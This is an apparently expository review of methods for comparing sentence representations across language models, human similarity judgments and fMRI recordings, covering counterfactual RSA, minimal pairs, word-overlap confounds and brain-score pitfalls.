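The smallest alteration gives a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one respect. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs of one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, such as "The dog barks" and "The dog bark". Other minimal pairs differ in meaning, such as "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog".

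An analyst can also hold one property fixed and let the rest vary. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, paired each of about 2,000 sentences with a paraphrase and with a "syntax twin", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but an unrelated meaning. For "We must carefully observe the rules", the paraphrase is "The rules must be followed with care" and the twin is "We can barely see the stars". They then tested whether, when two sentences are near neighbours in DeepSeek-V3, their twins or their paraphrases are near neighbours too. Their score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for randomly paired sentences.

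When Acevedo and colleagues kept the last six tokens' vectors separate, the score for syntax twins was above 0.7 in every layer. The score was lower when they averaged the vectors, because averaging discards information about word order, but it stayed above 0.4. For paraphrases, the score was low in the early layers and high in the middle ones, and averaging raised it. Averaging therefore makes meaning appear more prominent relative to form.

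Scrambling keeps a sentence's words but destroys their order. *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models* (2020) used it to check an earlier finding. Researchers had trained language models further on one type of sentence, found that the models adapted more to new sentences of that type than to other types, and credited this to syntax. When the paper scrambled the training sentences, the effect shrank but persisted for six of seven sentence types, so the models can't have learned the remaining part from word order.

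Replacing a sentence's content words with invented ones removes their meaning but keeps the grammar intact, as in "The blick morded the tarfle". Linguists call such sentences jabberwocky, after Lewis Carroll's poem.

### Counterfactual RSA

Wu and Khosla combine such alterations with a comparison between models. Their method, counterfactual RSA (CF-RSA), leaves the texts for model A intact. For model B, it measures the distance from each intact text $x_i$ to the altered version $g(x_j)$ of every other text:

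$$D^{B,g}_{ij}=d\big(f_B(x_i),\,f_B(g(x_j))\big),$$

where $f_B(x)$ is model B's activation vector for text $x$ and $d$ is correlation distance. The score is the Spearman correlation between these distances and model A's ordinary ones:

$$\text{CF-RSA}(A,B;g)=\rho\big(\{D^A_{ij}\}_{i\neq j},\,\{D^{B,g}_{ij}\}_{i\neq j}\big).$$

If the alteration does nothing, this equals ordinary RSA. Wu and Khosla take a fall below ordinary RSA as a sign that the agreement depends on the altered property. They tested four alterations, with 750 pairs from existing benchmarks for each:

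| What changes | Original | Altered | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical syntax | The journalist investigated which athlete the team had recruited. | "Athlete" and "team" change places, and "joined" replaces "recruited". | barely changes |
| Event roles | The president advised the doctor. | The doctor advised the president. | barely changes |
| Discourse order | The boy kicked the ball. The ball rolled away. | The same two sentences in reverse order. | barely changes |
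| Logical scope | Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel. | "A person" replaces "Nobody". | falls from 0.43 to 0.18 |

They found the same pattern with Procrustes and with an unrestricted linear map, both fitted on intact texts. They conclude that agreement on the first three kinds of text comes largely from shared words, while agreement on the last also reflects the texts' logical meaning.

### Why swapping roles may leave the score unchanged

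CF-RSA does not use the distance between a sentence and its own altered version, such as "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president". These distances lie on the diagonal of the table, which Wu and Khosla exclude because model A's diagonal contains only zeros. The score instead depends on distances such as the one between "The president advised the doctor" and an altered sentence about something else. Topic may largely determine these distances, regardless of how the model represents who did what to whom.

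Take two identical models with one coordinate for topic and another for who acts on whom. Three sentences have role values of 1, −1 and 1, and swapping the roles flips the sign. In a varied set, their topic values are 0, 4 and 10. In a narrow set, they are 0, 0.5 and 1. These are the Euclidean distances between the sentences, before and after the swap:

| Sentences | Varied, intact | Varied, swapped | Narrow, intact | Narrow, swapped |
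|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

The order of the distances doesn't change in the varied set, so CF-RSA is 1, but it reverses in the narrow set, so CF-RSA is −1. The models encode roles equally strongly in both sets, and every sentence lies exactly 2 units from its swapped version. A score can therefore barely change even when both models represent roles. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) describes the reverse problem, in which geometry irrelevant to the task makes networks with the same function look different under RSA.

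The four sets come from different benchmarks, so they may differ in variety. The event-role set combines two benchmarks, HANS and PAWS, and models could agree partly because they separate one benchmark's sentences from the other's. The syntax set comes from only one benchmark, so this separation can't explain all three of the small changes. A fairer comparison would apply several alterations to the same sentences.

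### A shift shared by all the altered texts

CF-RSA can also miss an alteration that moves every text in the same direction. If it adds a vector $s$ to each activation vector, the new squared Euclidean distances are

$$\lVert x_i-(x_j+s)\rVert^2=\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2+\lVert s\rVert^2-2\,s\cdot(x_i-x_j).$$

If $s$ is perpendicular to the differences among the original texts, the last term is zero. Every squared distance then grows by the same amount, so neither their order nor the score changes, however long $s$ is. Centring the altered texts on their own average would remove $s$.

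Making the same kind of change to different texts can shift their activations in partly similar directions. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studied the text encoder of a model that matches pictures with text. Adding "not" to a concept changed its vector by about 31% of the vector's length, and the changes for different concepts had an average cosine of 0.62. Zhou and colleagues subtracted each ungrammatical sentence's activation from that of its grammatical partner. The differences were much more alike within one narrow grammatical phenomenon than between phenomena.

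Subtraction also uses the matched pairs that CF-RSA leaves out. Zhou and colleagues computed these differences in 104 models and tested whether the same differences were similar to each other across models. On average, two models shared 47% of a pair's nearest neighbours in English, 41% in Chinese and 14% in Russian, compared with about 1% by chance in each language. They suggest that the overlap is highest in English because the models were trained on more English text.

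The English and Chinese figures don't support that ranking, because the neighbourhoods differed in size. Each sample had about 100 pairs per phenomenon, and the analysis used 67 neighbours in English, 38 in Chinese and 45 in Russian. If two models grouped pairs perfectly by phenomenon but their neighbours within each group were random, they would share about 68% of their neighbours in English, because each neighbourhood would include 67 of the 99 other pairs in the group. They would share 38% in Chinese and 45% in Russian. Only the Chinese score exceeds this benchmark. The English score could come entirely from imperfect agreement about which phenomenon each pair belongs to.

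### Direct tests of who did what to whom

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, did compare each sentence with its own altered versions. They wrote four versions of 94 sentences and measured each version's cosine similarity to its original in BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon. For "The lawyer saved the author", the versions were:

| | Active | Passive |
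|---|---|---|
| Same roles | The attorney rescued the writer. | The author was saved by the lawyer. |
| Reversed roles | The author saved the lawyer. | The attorney was rescued by the writer. |

If a model's distances mainly reflect roles, the passive "The author was saved by the lawyer" should be closer to the original, "The lawyer saved the author", than "The author saved the lawyer" is. In all four models, the sentence with the roles swapped was closer. Denning and colleagues conclude that syntax influences the activations more than roles do.

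Word overlap predicts the result at least as well. "The author saved the lawyer" has exactly the same words as the original. The passive with the same roles adds "was" and "by". The active version with synonyms shares only "the", as does the passive version with synonyms, which also adds two words. In the models, similarity to the original decreased in exactly this order. The passive with the original nouns was closer to the original than the active version with synonyms, even though the active version kept both the syntax and the roles.

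A second experiment tested whether information about roles was present but not reflected in the overall cosine. Denning and colleagues trained classifiers to judge whether two sentences had the same role assignments. They used 12 grammatical structures and tested the classifiers on structures left out of training. Most classifiers that used hidden states were right less than 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. But a classifier that used one of BERT's attention heads, the components that determine how strongly tokens draw on one another, was right 79% of the time.

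Wu and Khosla's finding on roles is probably not just an effect of varied topics, because roles seem to have little influence on hidden-state distances even when the sentences are matched. Averaging over tokens doesn't fully explain the weak influence either, since Denning and colleagues got similar results from single tokens and from averages. But BERT still computes something about roles, so weak agreement in hidden-state geometry doesn't show that a model ignores them.

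### Whether the fall for logical scope is about logic

The logical-scope pairs change words as well as logic. They turn "Nobody" into "A person", whereas swapping the president and the doctor keeps every word. The fall from 0.43 to 0.18 could therefore reflect the missing negative word.

Wu and Khosla reply that the gap between the intact and altered scores is smallest in the first layer and grows through the middle of the network. They argue that the gap should not grow in this way if it came only from different input words. Their syntax example provides some further support, because it changes "recruited" to "joined" and such changes hardly affected the score.

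This makes a purely lexical explanation less likely, but it doesn't show that the models track scope, meaning which part of a sentence a negation applies to. Later layers could amplify the effect of "nobody" without tracking its scope. A stricter pair would be "A dog that is not barking is running" and "A dog that is barking is not running", which contain the same words but apply "not" to different verbs. Wu and Khosla say they can't identify a single cause because their alterations may change several properties at once.

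The direction of the changes could also matter. If the alteration removes a negation from some texts and adds one to others, it reverses which texts are alike in this respect, and the score can collapse as it did in the narrow set above. If every alteration removed a negation, the change would be closer to a shared shift, which the score can miss.

The fall also doesn't require any similarity in how the two models handle scope, because only model B receives altered text. If B's response to the alteration is unrelated to A's geometry, the new score is roughly

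$$\text{CF-RSA}(A,B;g)\approx\text{RSA}(A,B)\times\text{CF-RSA}(B,B;g),$$

where the last factor compares model B with itself. A self-comparison of about 0.42 would turn 0.43 into 0.18. Reporting this self-comparison would show whether the fall says anything about the two models together, or only that B is sensitive to the change. A more direct test would alter the texts for both models and ask whether their distances change in the same way.

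### Sets with one property held fixed

Wu and Khosla also built five kinds of set in which one property stays the same. Each kind has 150 groups, and each group has one anchor sentence and 50 neighbours that share the property with it. They computed RSA among the 50 neighbours in each group, then averaged over groups:

| Held fixed | Free to vary | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| Task or correct answer | Phrasing and framing | 0.52 |
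| Meaning | Wording and syntax | 0.50 |
| Discourse context | Sentences within that context | 0.46 |
| Relations between entities | Which entities take part | 0.44 |
| Syntax | Content words and meaning | 0.33 |
| Nothing (the anchor sentences) | Everything | 0.48 |

Agreement therefore doesn't depend only on broad contrasts between unrelated sentences. This result differs from the low scores that neighbourhood-weighted RSA gives for sentences close together in activation space, because sentences with the same syntax or task can be far apart in that space.

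The 0.50 measures agreement about wording and form, since the 50 sentences in a group all mean the same thing. The 0.33 measures agreement about content words and meaning among sentences with the same syntax. If agreement on ordinary text came almost entirely from topic, this score should have stayed near 0.48. The drop suggests that differences in sentence form account for part of the usual agreement, although less varied sentences can also lower correlations for purely statistical reasons. The same-syntax sentences had the lowest score at every depth and under all three measures.

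The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash generated these sentences, code checked properties such as length and repetition, and a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, audited them. This process discarded at least 29,780 sentences, more than half from the syntax sets and only 27 from the discourse sets. Wu and Khosla then checked ten random examples of each kind by hand and found no errors, but ten correct examples are still compatible with an error rate of up to about 25%. The auditing model may also miss some of the generating model's errors because the two are from the same family, and a model that has to write 50 paraphrases may repeat patterns that other models easily detect. These concerns also apply to the paraphrases in the next experiment and to the hierarchical-syntax pairs in the counterfactual test. Those pairs come from ROLE-1500, a benchmark whose makers used a language model to extend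 an older, smaller set.

### Paraphrased and scrambled sentences

In another experiment, Wu and Khosla gave one model 750 intact sentences and the other model one of four versions of them:

| The other model's input | RSA |
|---|---|
| The same sentences | 0.47 |
| Paraphrases | 0.44 |
| Scrambled sentences | 0.22 |
| Shuffled lists of the content words | 0.21 |

Paraphrasing hardly lowers the score, even though it changes many words. Scrambling halves the score while keeping every word, so shared words alone can't explain the agreement. In the first layer, scrambled sentences score nearly as high as intact ones and higher than paraphrases, but paraphrases overtake them within the early layers. Acevedo and colleagues also found that paraphrases became more alike with depth.

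The fall is less clear evidence that agreement depends on the meaning of whole sentences. Each scrambled sentence has its own random order, which could add noise to the second model's distances. Scrambled text is also unlike most of what a model saw in training. One random order may change a sentence's meaning by putting "not" beside a different verb, while another may only make the sentence clumsy, and the score does not separate the two cases.

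### Agreement on invented words

When both models read the same word lists, they agreed much better. In this experiment, Wu and Khosla started from 750 sentences in existing datasets. They removed meaning by replacing content words with invented ones, and removed structure by dropping the small grammatical words and shuffling the rest:

| | Sentence structure kept | Sentence structure removed |
|---|---|---|
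| Real words | Natural sentences: highest score | Word lists: 0.38 |
| Invented words | Jabberwocky: 0.34 | Nonword lists: 0.31 |

Replacing only one noun, verb or adjective left the score at about 0.48. Word lists scored 0.38 here and 0.21 in the previous experiment. The two experiments used different sentences, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that models can represent disordered words similarly to one another even when a list and a sentence produce different geometries.

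The 0.31 for nonword lists is the most useful figure for judging the others. These lists have no sentence structure and no real content words, yet much of their arrangement is still the same across models. One reason may be that Wu and Khosla replaced every occurrence of a given word with the same invented word, so if two sentences shared "doctor", their nonword lists share its replacement. The lists also keep differences in length and spelling, because the program that invented the words matched the length and letter patterns of the originals.

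Two models could therefore agree only because the similarities among the input texts are the same for both, as with the random networks in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. Running the nonword lists through untrained copies of the models would show how much of the 0.31 comes from these similarities. Using a new invented word for every occurrence would remove the repeated words, but not the similarities in length and spelling.

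On another set of sentences and lists, written by people for a brain study, natural sentences again scored highest, but word lists, jabberwocky and nonword lists differed less from one another. The ranking of these three is therefore less certain than the finding that natural sentences score highest.

### Crossing shared words with shared meaning

Words and meaning are especially hard to separate in natural writing, because people can reverse an instruction by changing one word but often restate it in many new words. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) found that reversals shared about 72% of their distinct words with the original, while full restatements shared only about 6%. One embedding model gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 for two versions of an instruction, one to "withhold" a study drug and the other to "administer" it.

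Frias tested nine configurations of text-embedding models on two tasks. When reversals of meaning stayed close to the original wording and restatements did not, every reversal scored as more similar to its original than any restatement did in 13 of the 18 tests. When Frias matched the word overlap, the models ranked a same-meaning pair above a reversed pair between 44% and 82% of the time, where chance is 50%. The unmatched texts had made even the better models appear to get meaning backwards. The study is small, with ten pairs in each cell, and covers models built for comparing texts, but unmatched word overlap could cause the same mistake with any activation vectors.

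A two-by-two set avoids it by including all four combinations. Start with "The lawyer paid the doctor", and make every variant passive so that grammar can't separate them:

| | Same meaning | Reversed roles |
|---|---|---|
| Same content words | The doctor was paid by the lawyer. | The lawyer was paid by the doctor. |
| Different content words | A physician was compensated by an attorney. | An attorney was compensated by a physician. |

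The two sentences in each row contain the same words, apart from "a" and "an" changing places. Each hypothesis predicts a different pattern of squared distances from the starting sentence, after subtracting the constant cost of the passive:

| What determines distance | Same words, same meaning | Same words, reversed | Different words, same meaning | Different words, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
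| Words only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Meaning only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both equally | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Mostly words, some meaning | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Order of the two people | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The effect of meaning is the average gap within the two rows:

$$M=\tfrac12\big[(d_{\text{same words, reversed}}-d_{\text{same words, same}})+(d_{\text{different words, reversed}}-d_{\text{different words, same}})\big].$$

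This gives 1 for the model that mostly follows words, even though words affect its distances nine times as much as meaning does. Comparing only "same words, reversed" with "different words, same meaning" would give 1 against 9, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that meaning has no effect.

The order of the two people shifts $M$ in the opposite direction, so it could hide a real effect of meaning. A second set can reverse this bias with "It was the lawyer that paid the doctor" and "It was the lawyer that the doctor paid". The lawyer comes first in both sentences, and the wording around the verb favours the one with the same meaning. An effect that appears in both sets is unlikely to come from word order.

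Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, used a similar design for single words. They compared activations for one word with two meanings, such as a river "bank" and a financial "bank", with activations for synonyms. In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, a shared word produced more similarity than a shared meaning. They expressed the advantage as a share of the full range between the most and least similar conditions:

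$$R_{\text{lex}}=\frac{\text{same word, different meaning}-\text{different word, same meaning}}{\text{same word, same meaning}-\text{different word, different meaning}}.$$

In GPT-2, this ratio fell from 0.74 in the early layers to 0.29 in the late ones, so meaning had more influence in deeper layers but still less than the word itself. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the effect isn't merely inherited from the input vectors. But the ratio in those vectors was already 0.71 to 0.88, so an inherited effect that fades with depth could explain much of it.

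To compare two models, an analyst would build several hundred such sets and compute $M$ for each set in each model. If the average $M$ is positive in both models, both respond to the reversal. Correlating the two lists of $M$ values then tests whether the same reversals have the largest effects in both models. An ordinary RSA score over all the sentences wouldn't test this, because two models whose activations reflected only the words in each sentence would still score 1.

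## Comparing models with human judgments and brain recordings

The distances between sentences can be similar in two language models and still differ from those in people. To test this, a researcher needs a table of distances for people as well. Activation vectors can't be copied from a person as they can from a model, so the researcher has to build this table from ratings, choices or brain scans. The method of collecting the human data therefore also affects the score.

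### Turning choices into distances

The most direct method is to ask people how similar two texts are, for example on a scale from 1 to 7, and average their answers. People use such scales differently, so many researchers ask for choices instead. In an odd-one-out task, a participant sees three words and picks the one that fits least. The remaining pair scores 1 and the other two pairs score 0. The similarity of two words is their average score over all the triplets that contain both.

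Suppose one person picks the odd one out in every triplet from "cat", "dog", "table" and "justice". She picks "justice" whenever it appears, and "table" when it appears with both animals. If "chair" replaces "justice", she picks whichever word is the only animal or the only piece of furniture in the triplet.

| Pair | With "justice" | With "chair" |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 1 | 1 |
| Cat and table | 0.5 | 0 |
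| Dog and table | 0.5 | 0 |
| Table and the fourth word | 0 | 1 |

In an odd-one-out task, a person sees three words and picks the one that least belongs. The similarity of two words is the share of triplets containing both in which neither is picked. Like centred cosines, these similarities depend on the set of words. If the set includes "justice", a person may sometimes pair "cat" with "table" because both are things one can touch. If it contains only animals and furniture, she never pairs them, and their similarity falls to zero although she hasn't changed her mind about either. Each triplet scores 1 for the pair left together and 0 for the other two pairs, so the average similarity is always one third, even if all the words are breeds of dog.

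### Concrete and abstract words

Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025), in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models is implicitly driven by a Concreteness Effect*, used this task to study concreteness, the extent to which a word refers to something people can perceive with their senses. They chose 40 German nouns that varied in concreteness and gave triplets of them to 40 German speakers. They didn't mention concreteness until afterwards, when they asked the same people to rate how concrete each noun was.

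Forty nouns form 9,880 triplets. Each of the 40 participants judged 247 different triplets, so only one person judged each triplet. The resulting table combines their judgments, and no individual's geometry can be recovered from it.

For each model, Iaia and colleagues correlated the distances between its word vectors with the distances from the human choices. They also correlated the models' distances with differences in rated concreteness:

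| Model | Human choices | Concreteness ratings |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| fastText | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| BERT large | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| BERT base | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

Like word2vec, fastText gives each word one fixed vector. For BERT and GPT-2, the researchers used the input embeddings, so their lower scores don't measure how well the models' hidden states match people.

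To find out how much of the match came from concreteness, they trained a regression to predict word vectors from concreteness scores. They subtracted its predictions from the vectors of the 40 nouns and computed the similarity scores again. The scores fell by 20.6% on average, and by 26% for word2vec. Removing word frequency, word length or spelling similarity changed the scores by less than 8%.

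Concreteness therefore mattered most among the properties they compared in this way, but about four fifths of the match remained after they removed its effect, so "driven by" in the paper's title is too strong. The regression removes only linear effects, so concreteness could account for more than the other fifth. However, the choice of nouns favoured concreteness. Iaia and colleagues took them from a cluster of related words with an unusually wide range of concreteness, and included eight very concrete and eight very abstract ones. They kept most other properties within a narrow range, and acknowledge that this may be why word length seemed not to matter. In a set of animal names, concreteness would hardly vary, so it could explain almost none of the match.

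The 40 nouns also can't firmly separate concreteness from imageability, which is how easily a word brings a picture to mind, because the two correlated at 0.93. However, removing imageability lowered the scores less than removing concreteness did.

### Whether a cat is closer to a rat or a meow

*CAT, RAT, MEOW* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) used a different triplet task, in which people had chosen which of two words was closer in meaning to an anchor word. At least 17 people judged each of the 2,539 triplets, and the majority's choice counted as the human answer. A model's choice was the word whose activation vector had the higher cosine similarity to the anchor's. The model's score was the share of triplets on which it matched the majority, so guessing would score about 0.5.

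Across 32 models with up to 9 billion parameters, the best layer of each model scored between 0.59 and 0.82. The average person agreed with the majority 82% of the time, so Linhardt and colleagues conclude that even small models can reach human-level alignment. The highest-scoring model without instruction training had only 450 million parameters. Picking the best layer inflates these scores only slightly, because the chance error with 2,539 triplets is about 0.008.

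A model could still score above 0.82, and would score 1 if it always chose the majority's answer. A person and a model with the same score can also make different mistakes. People differ from the majority mostly on triplets where opinion is divided, but a model can also fail on triplets where nearly everyone agrees. With the anchor "cat", most people chose "meow" over "rat", but every model without instruction training chose "rat". The question doesn't specify whether to prefer the same kind of thing ("rat") or something associated with the anchor ("meow"). The strength of a model's preference for one word also correlated only weakly with how strongly people agreed.

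Instruction training raised the scores of the Qwen2.5 models from about 0.67 to about 0.79. The training may have reorganised their word representations, but some of the gain could come from the measure, because a few huge coordinates can dominate cosine similarity in Qwen2.5 models.

Linhardt and colleagues also asked the instruction-trained models the question in words. The smallest Qwen2.5 model gave the majority's answer only 44% of the time, although its hidden states scored 0.80, so the hidden states contained a distinction that the answers didn't reveal. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 0.79 on both tests.

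### The same model, asked in two ways

Without a scanner, researchers can observe only people's answers. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) tested how much answers reveal about hidden states in language models, where both can be observed. The study had no human participants. It gave eight models two tasks from psychology, using a shared vocabulary of 5,000 nouns, and ran more than 17.5 million trials.

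In the forced-choice task, a model saw a cue word and 16 candidates and picked the two most related to the cue. Over 313 trials per cue, every other word in the vocabulary appeared as a candidate once. In the free-association task, the model saw only the cue and produced five associated words, and the researchers repeated this 126 times per cue. For each task, two cues counted as similar if they led to similar responses. Schiekiera and colleagues then compared these similarities with those in the model's own hidden states, averaged over layers and prompts:

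| Compared with a model's hidden states | Correlation over word pairs | Overlap of 5 nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other models | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Its own forced choices | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| fastText vectors | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Its own free associations | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| BERT vectors | 0.11 | 0.16 |

Over all word pairs, a model's free associations matched its hidden states slightly less well than did vectors from fastText, an unrelated system. For the five nearest neighbours, though, free association did almost as well as forced choice. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the weaker match over all pairs to free associations being sparse. "Dog" and "wolf" may both produce "bark", but "dog" may share no responses with "invoice" or "umbrella". Both of those pairs then get a similarity of zero, so the data can't show which is more similar. Forced choice makes the model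 compare every cue with every word, so it also provides information about distant pairs.

The gap between the tasks was also larger for abstract categories such as feelings (about 0.30) than for plants, animals and food (about 0.13). If the same is true of human data, two studies could reach different conclusions about how well people match a model because one used free association and the other forced choice, or because one used more abstract words.

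A model's answers contained little information specific to that model. Schiekiera and colleagues used fastText, BERT and the other models' hidden states to predict a model's hidden-state similarities for new words. Adding the model's own forced choices raised the share of variance explained by only 0.022, and adding its free associations raised it by 0.002.

### From brain scans to a score

Most brain comparisons use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. An analyst can treat the voxel responses to each sentence as a vector, build an RDM and apply RSA. The more common method is an encoding model, which learns a separate regression for each voxel:

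$$\hat y_v(x)=w_v\cdot h(x),$$

where $h(x)$ is the language model's activation vector for sentence $x$ and $w_v$ is a list of weights. The analyst fits the weights on some sentences and predicts the responses to others. Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, call the correlation between predicted and actual responses the brain score. They also estimate a noise ceiling, which is how well other people's responses to the same sentences predict this person's.

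The regression makes an encoding model much more flexible than RSA. With 768 coordinates and 384 sentences, it has more weights than sentences to fit, so without a penalty on the weights it could reproduce almost any pattern of responses. The evidence therefore comes entirely from the held-out sentences, which must be independent of the ones used for fitting.

### Sentences with the same words and different meanings

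Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026), in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations of sentence meaning*, used RSA with sentences designed to separate the effect of meaning from that of shared words. They wrote 108 sentences in six groups, each built around a base sentence such as "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variants add details or replace a word. Others swap the roles, as in "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". This extends minimal pairs to longer and more varied sentences. Thirty people read the sentences in a scanner, and about 500 others rated the similarity of pairs online.

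Of the 5,778 pairs, 4,860 combine sentences from different groups, and these sentences have little in common. Any method that can distinguish sentences about cameramen from sentences about psychologists gets these pairs roughly right. Over all pairs, transformers matched activity in the brain's language regions no better than simple averages of word vectors did.

The table compares four methods on the 918 pairs within groups, which are the harder test. AMR-Smatch compares graphs of who did what to whom. VerbNet-CN uses GPT-4 to label each word's role in the sentence, then compares the sentences role by role. The transformer row averages five models.

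| Method | Brain, within groups | Ratings, within groups | Ratings, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 | 0.510 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.661 | 0.564 |
| AMR-Smatch | 0.047 | 0.533 | 0.416 |
| VerbNet-CN | 0.070 | 0.683 | 0.461 |

Fodor and colleagues conclude that the brain's arrangement of sentences depends strongly on roles and that transformers are not sensitive enough to them, though they note that transformers carry information about roles. They had predicted that VerbNet-CN would beat the transformers and that the transformers would beat word averages. When asked directly to rate similarity, GPT-4 gave ratings that correlated with people's at 0.838 within groups.

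Fodor and colleagues attribute the negative values to swapped sentences, which share most of their words but produce different brain patterns. This can't be the full explanation. On the same pairs, word averages correlated at 0.437 with people's ratings, so sentences with similar words also tended to be close in judged meaning. Although the raters agreed closely with one another, their ratings had a correlation of almost zero with the brain data, which Fodor and colleagues call surprising. If brain distances within a group followed meaning as people judge it, both word averages and ratings should have correlated positively with those distances.

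The raters compared two sentences side by side, while the people in the scanner read one at a time, so the brain data may reflect something that raters ignore. For example, VerbNet-CN might partly track whether both sentences mention a place or a time. The study is good evidence that word overlap doesn't explain the distances in the brain data within a group, but weaker evidence that sentence meaning does. The error bars come from resampling people, so they don't show how the ranking would change with six new base sentences.

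### Sentences on which models disagree

Researchers can also use the models to choose the sentences. Hosseini, Zaslavsky and colleagues (2023), in *Teasing apart the representational spaces of ANN language models*, wanted to find out which of seven language models best matches the brain. Sentences for which all seven models produce similar RDMs can't show which one matches best, so they searched 8,409 sentences for a set of 200 on which the models' RDMs differed as much as possible. Eight people then listened to these sentences in a scanner.

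All seven models predicted the brain responses poorly, though Hosseini and colleagues had expected some to do better than others. The models did much better on an older benchmark of written sentences, where the brain responses were about as reliable. The researchers also checked that the new sentences didn't have unusual linguistic properties.

The researchers then selected sets of 100 sentences from the older benchmark. The models predicted brain responses best for sentences they agreed on, less well for random sentences, and worst for those they disagreed on. The high-agreement sentences therefore come only from existing data.

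One explanation is that each model's geometry has a part shared by all the models and a part specific to that model, and that only the shared part resembles the brain. Choosing sentences on which the models disagree gives more weight to the specific parts, so every model's score falls. If this explanation is right, agreement between models would be a useful guide to what they have in common with people.

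The benchmark's structure could also contribute. The preprint of *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure* describes its sentences as coming from short passages, usually four sentences long. Two sentences from one passage share a topic, so models will tend to place them close together, and a regression fitted on one can help predict the other. A search for sentences on which models agree might therefore pick several from the same passages. Counting the passages in each set, or holding out whole passages, would test this.

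Hosseini and colleagues published a fuller study in 2024. According to *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026), that study again found that models diverge from brains on the stimuli where the models disagree most with each other. The same paper argues that researchers still lack a stable measure of agreement for a single stimulus. RDM-based selection has this problem because whether a sentence counts as high-agreement depends on the other sentences in the set.

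### What else can produce a brain match

Blood oxygen rises and falls over several seconds, so scans taken close together are similar whatever a person is hearing. This is called autocorrelation. Suppose the correlation between two scans halves with each step in time: 0.5 for neighbours, 0.25 for scans two steps apart, and so on. If an analyst holds out single scans at random, the scans on either side will usually be in the fitting data. The best prediction from those two neighbours has a correlation with the held-out scan of

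$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.5^2}{1+0.5^2}}=0.63.$$

This prediction uses no information about language. A language model's activations also change gradually through a story, because each one reflects the text before it. A regression can use them to estimate a scan's position in the story and benefit from the same effect. Holding out a long block of scans mostly prevents this, since scans ten steps apart have a correlation of only 0.001.

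Passages cause a similar problem even when a researcher estimates one response per sentence. If the researcher randomly splits 384 sentences from four-sentence passages into five parts, more than 99% of the test sentences will share a passage with a sentence in the fitting data.

Sentence length is harder to remove than it looks. The usual method is a partial correlation, which estimates how well two tables of similarities $A$ and $B$ match once their relation to a third table $L$ is taken out:

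$$r_{AB\cdot L}=\frac{r_{AB}-r_{AL}\,r_{BL}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AL}^2)(1-r_{BL}^2)}}.$$

A model's similarity table and the brain's can correlate at 0.25 only because each correlates at 0.5 with similarity in length. Their partial correlation, which controls for length, is then zero. Fodor and colleagues controlled for differences in length this way, but a strong pattern remained in which pairs of long sentences produced similar activity in many brain regions and pairs of short ones didn't. The control couldn't remove this pattern because two long sentences can have the same length difference as two short ones. The main results stayed similar when the researchers also controlled for the length of the shorter sentence in each pair.

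Controls can also change which layer of a model appears most similar to the brain. Over all sentence pairs, Llama 3's best match was at layer 2, but it moved to about layer 28 when Fodor and colleagues controlled for activity in the visual cortex. The early peak probably reflected the sentences' length or appearance on the screen.

Word frequency could be a confound too. In the concreteness study, BERT large's distances correlated at 0.19 with differences in word frequency, but the human choices showed no such relation once Iaia and colleagues had accounted for concreteness. Brain activity might still depend on frequency, because people process rare words more slowly. Fodor and colleagues also cite an analysis that controlled for several confounds at once, in which fixed word vectors and the number of words a person hears during each scan together accounted for most of what transformers could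 explain. Other studies they cite found high brain scores for untrained transformers.

### The match that remains after controls

Some matches between language models and brain recordings persist under stricter analysis. Fodor (2025), in *How well do language models describe the brain*, reanalysed six fMRI datasets with 74 participants. To reduce autocorrelation, he split the stories into sentences and estimated one brain response for each. Every model he tested still correlated positively with every dataset, under both encoding models and RSA. But large language models were only modestly and inconsistently better than fixed word vectors.

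The remaining match seems to depend more on words than on grammar. In *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) altered the 627 sentences of the older benchmark before giving them to a language model, but kept the brain responses to the original sentences. They shuffled words, removed some, or substituted other sentences. They found that the content of the words contributed most to the match, so the match does reflect meaning, though at the level of words.

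*Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space across different languages* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest evidence that the match between language models and brains reflects more than the form of the words. Native speakers of English, Chinese and French listened to the same story, each group in its own language. Encoding models fitted to listeners of one language predicted brain activity in listeners of another, both in regions that process language and in others associated with following a story.

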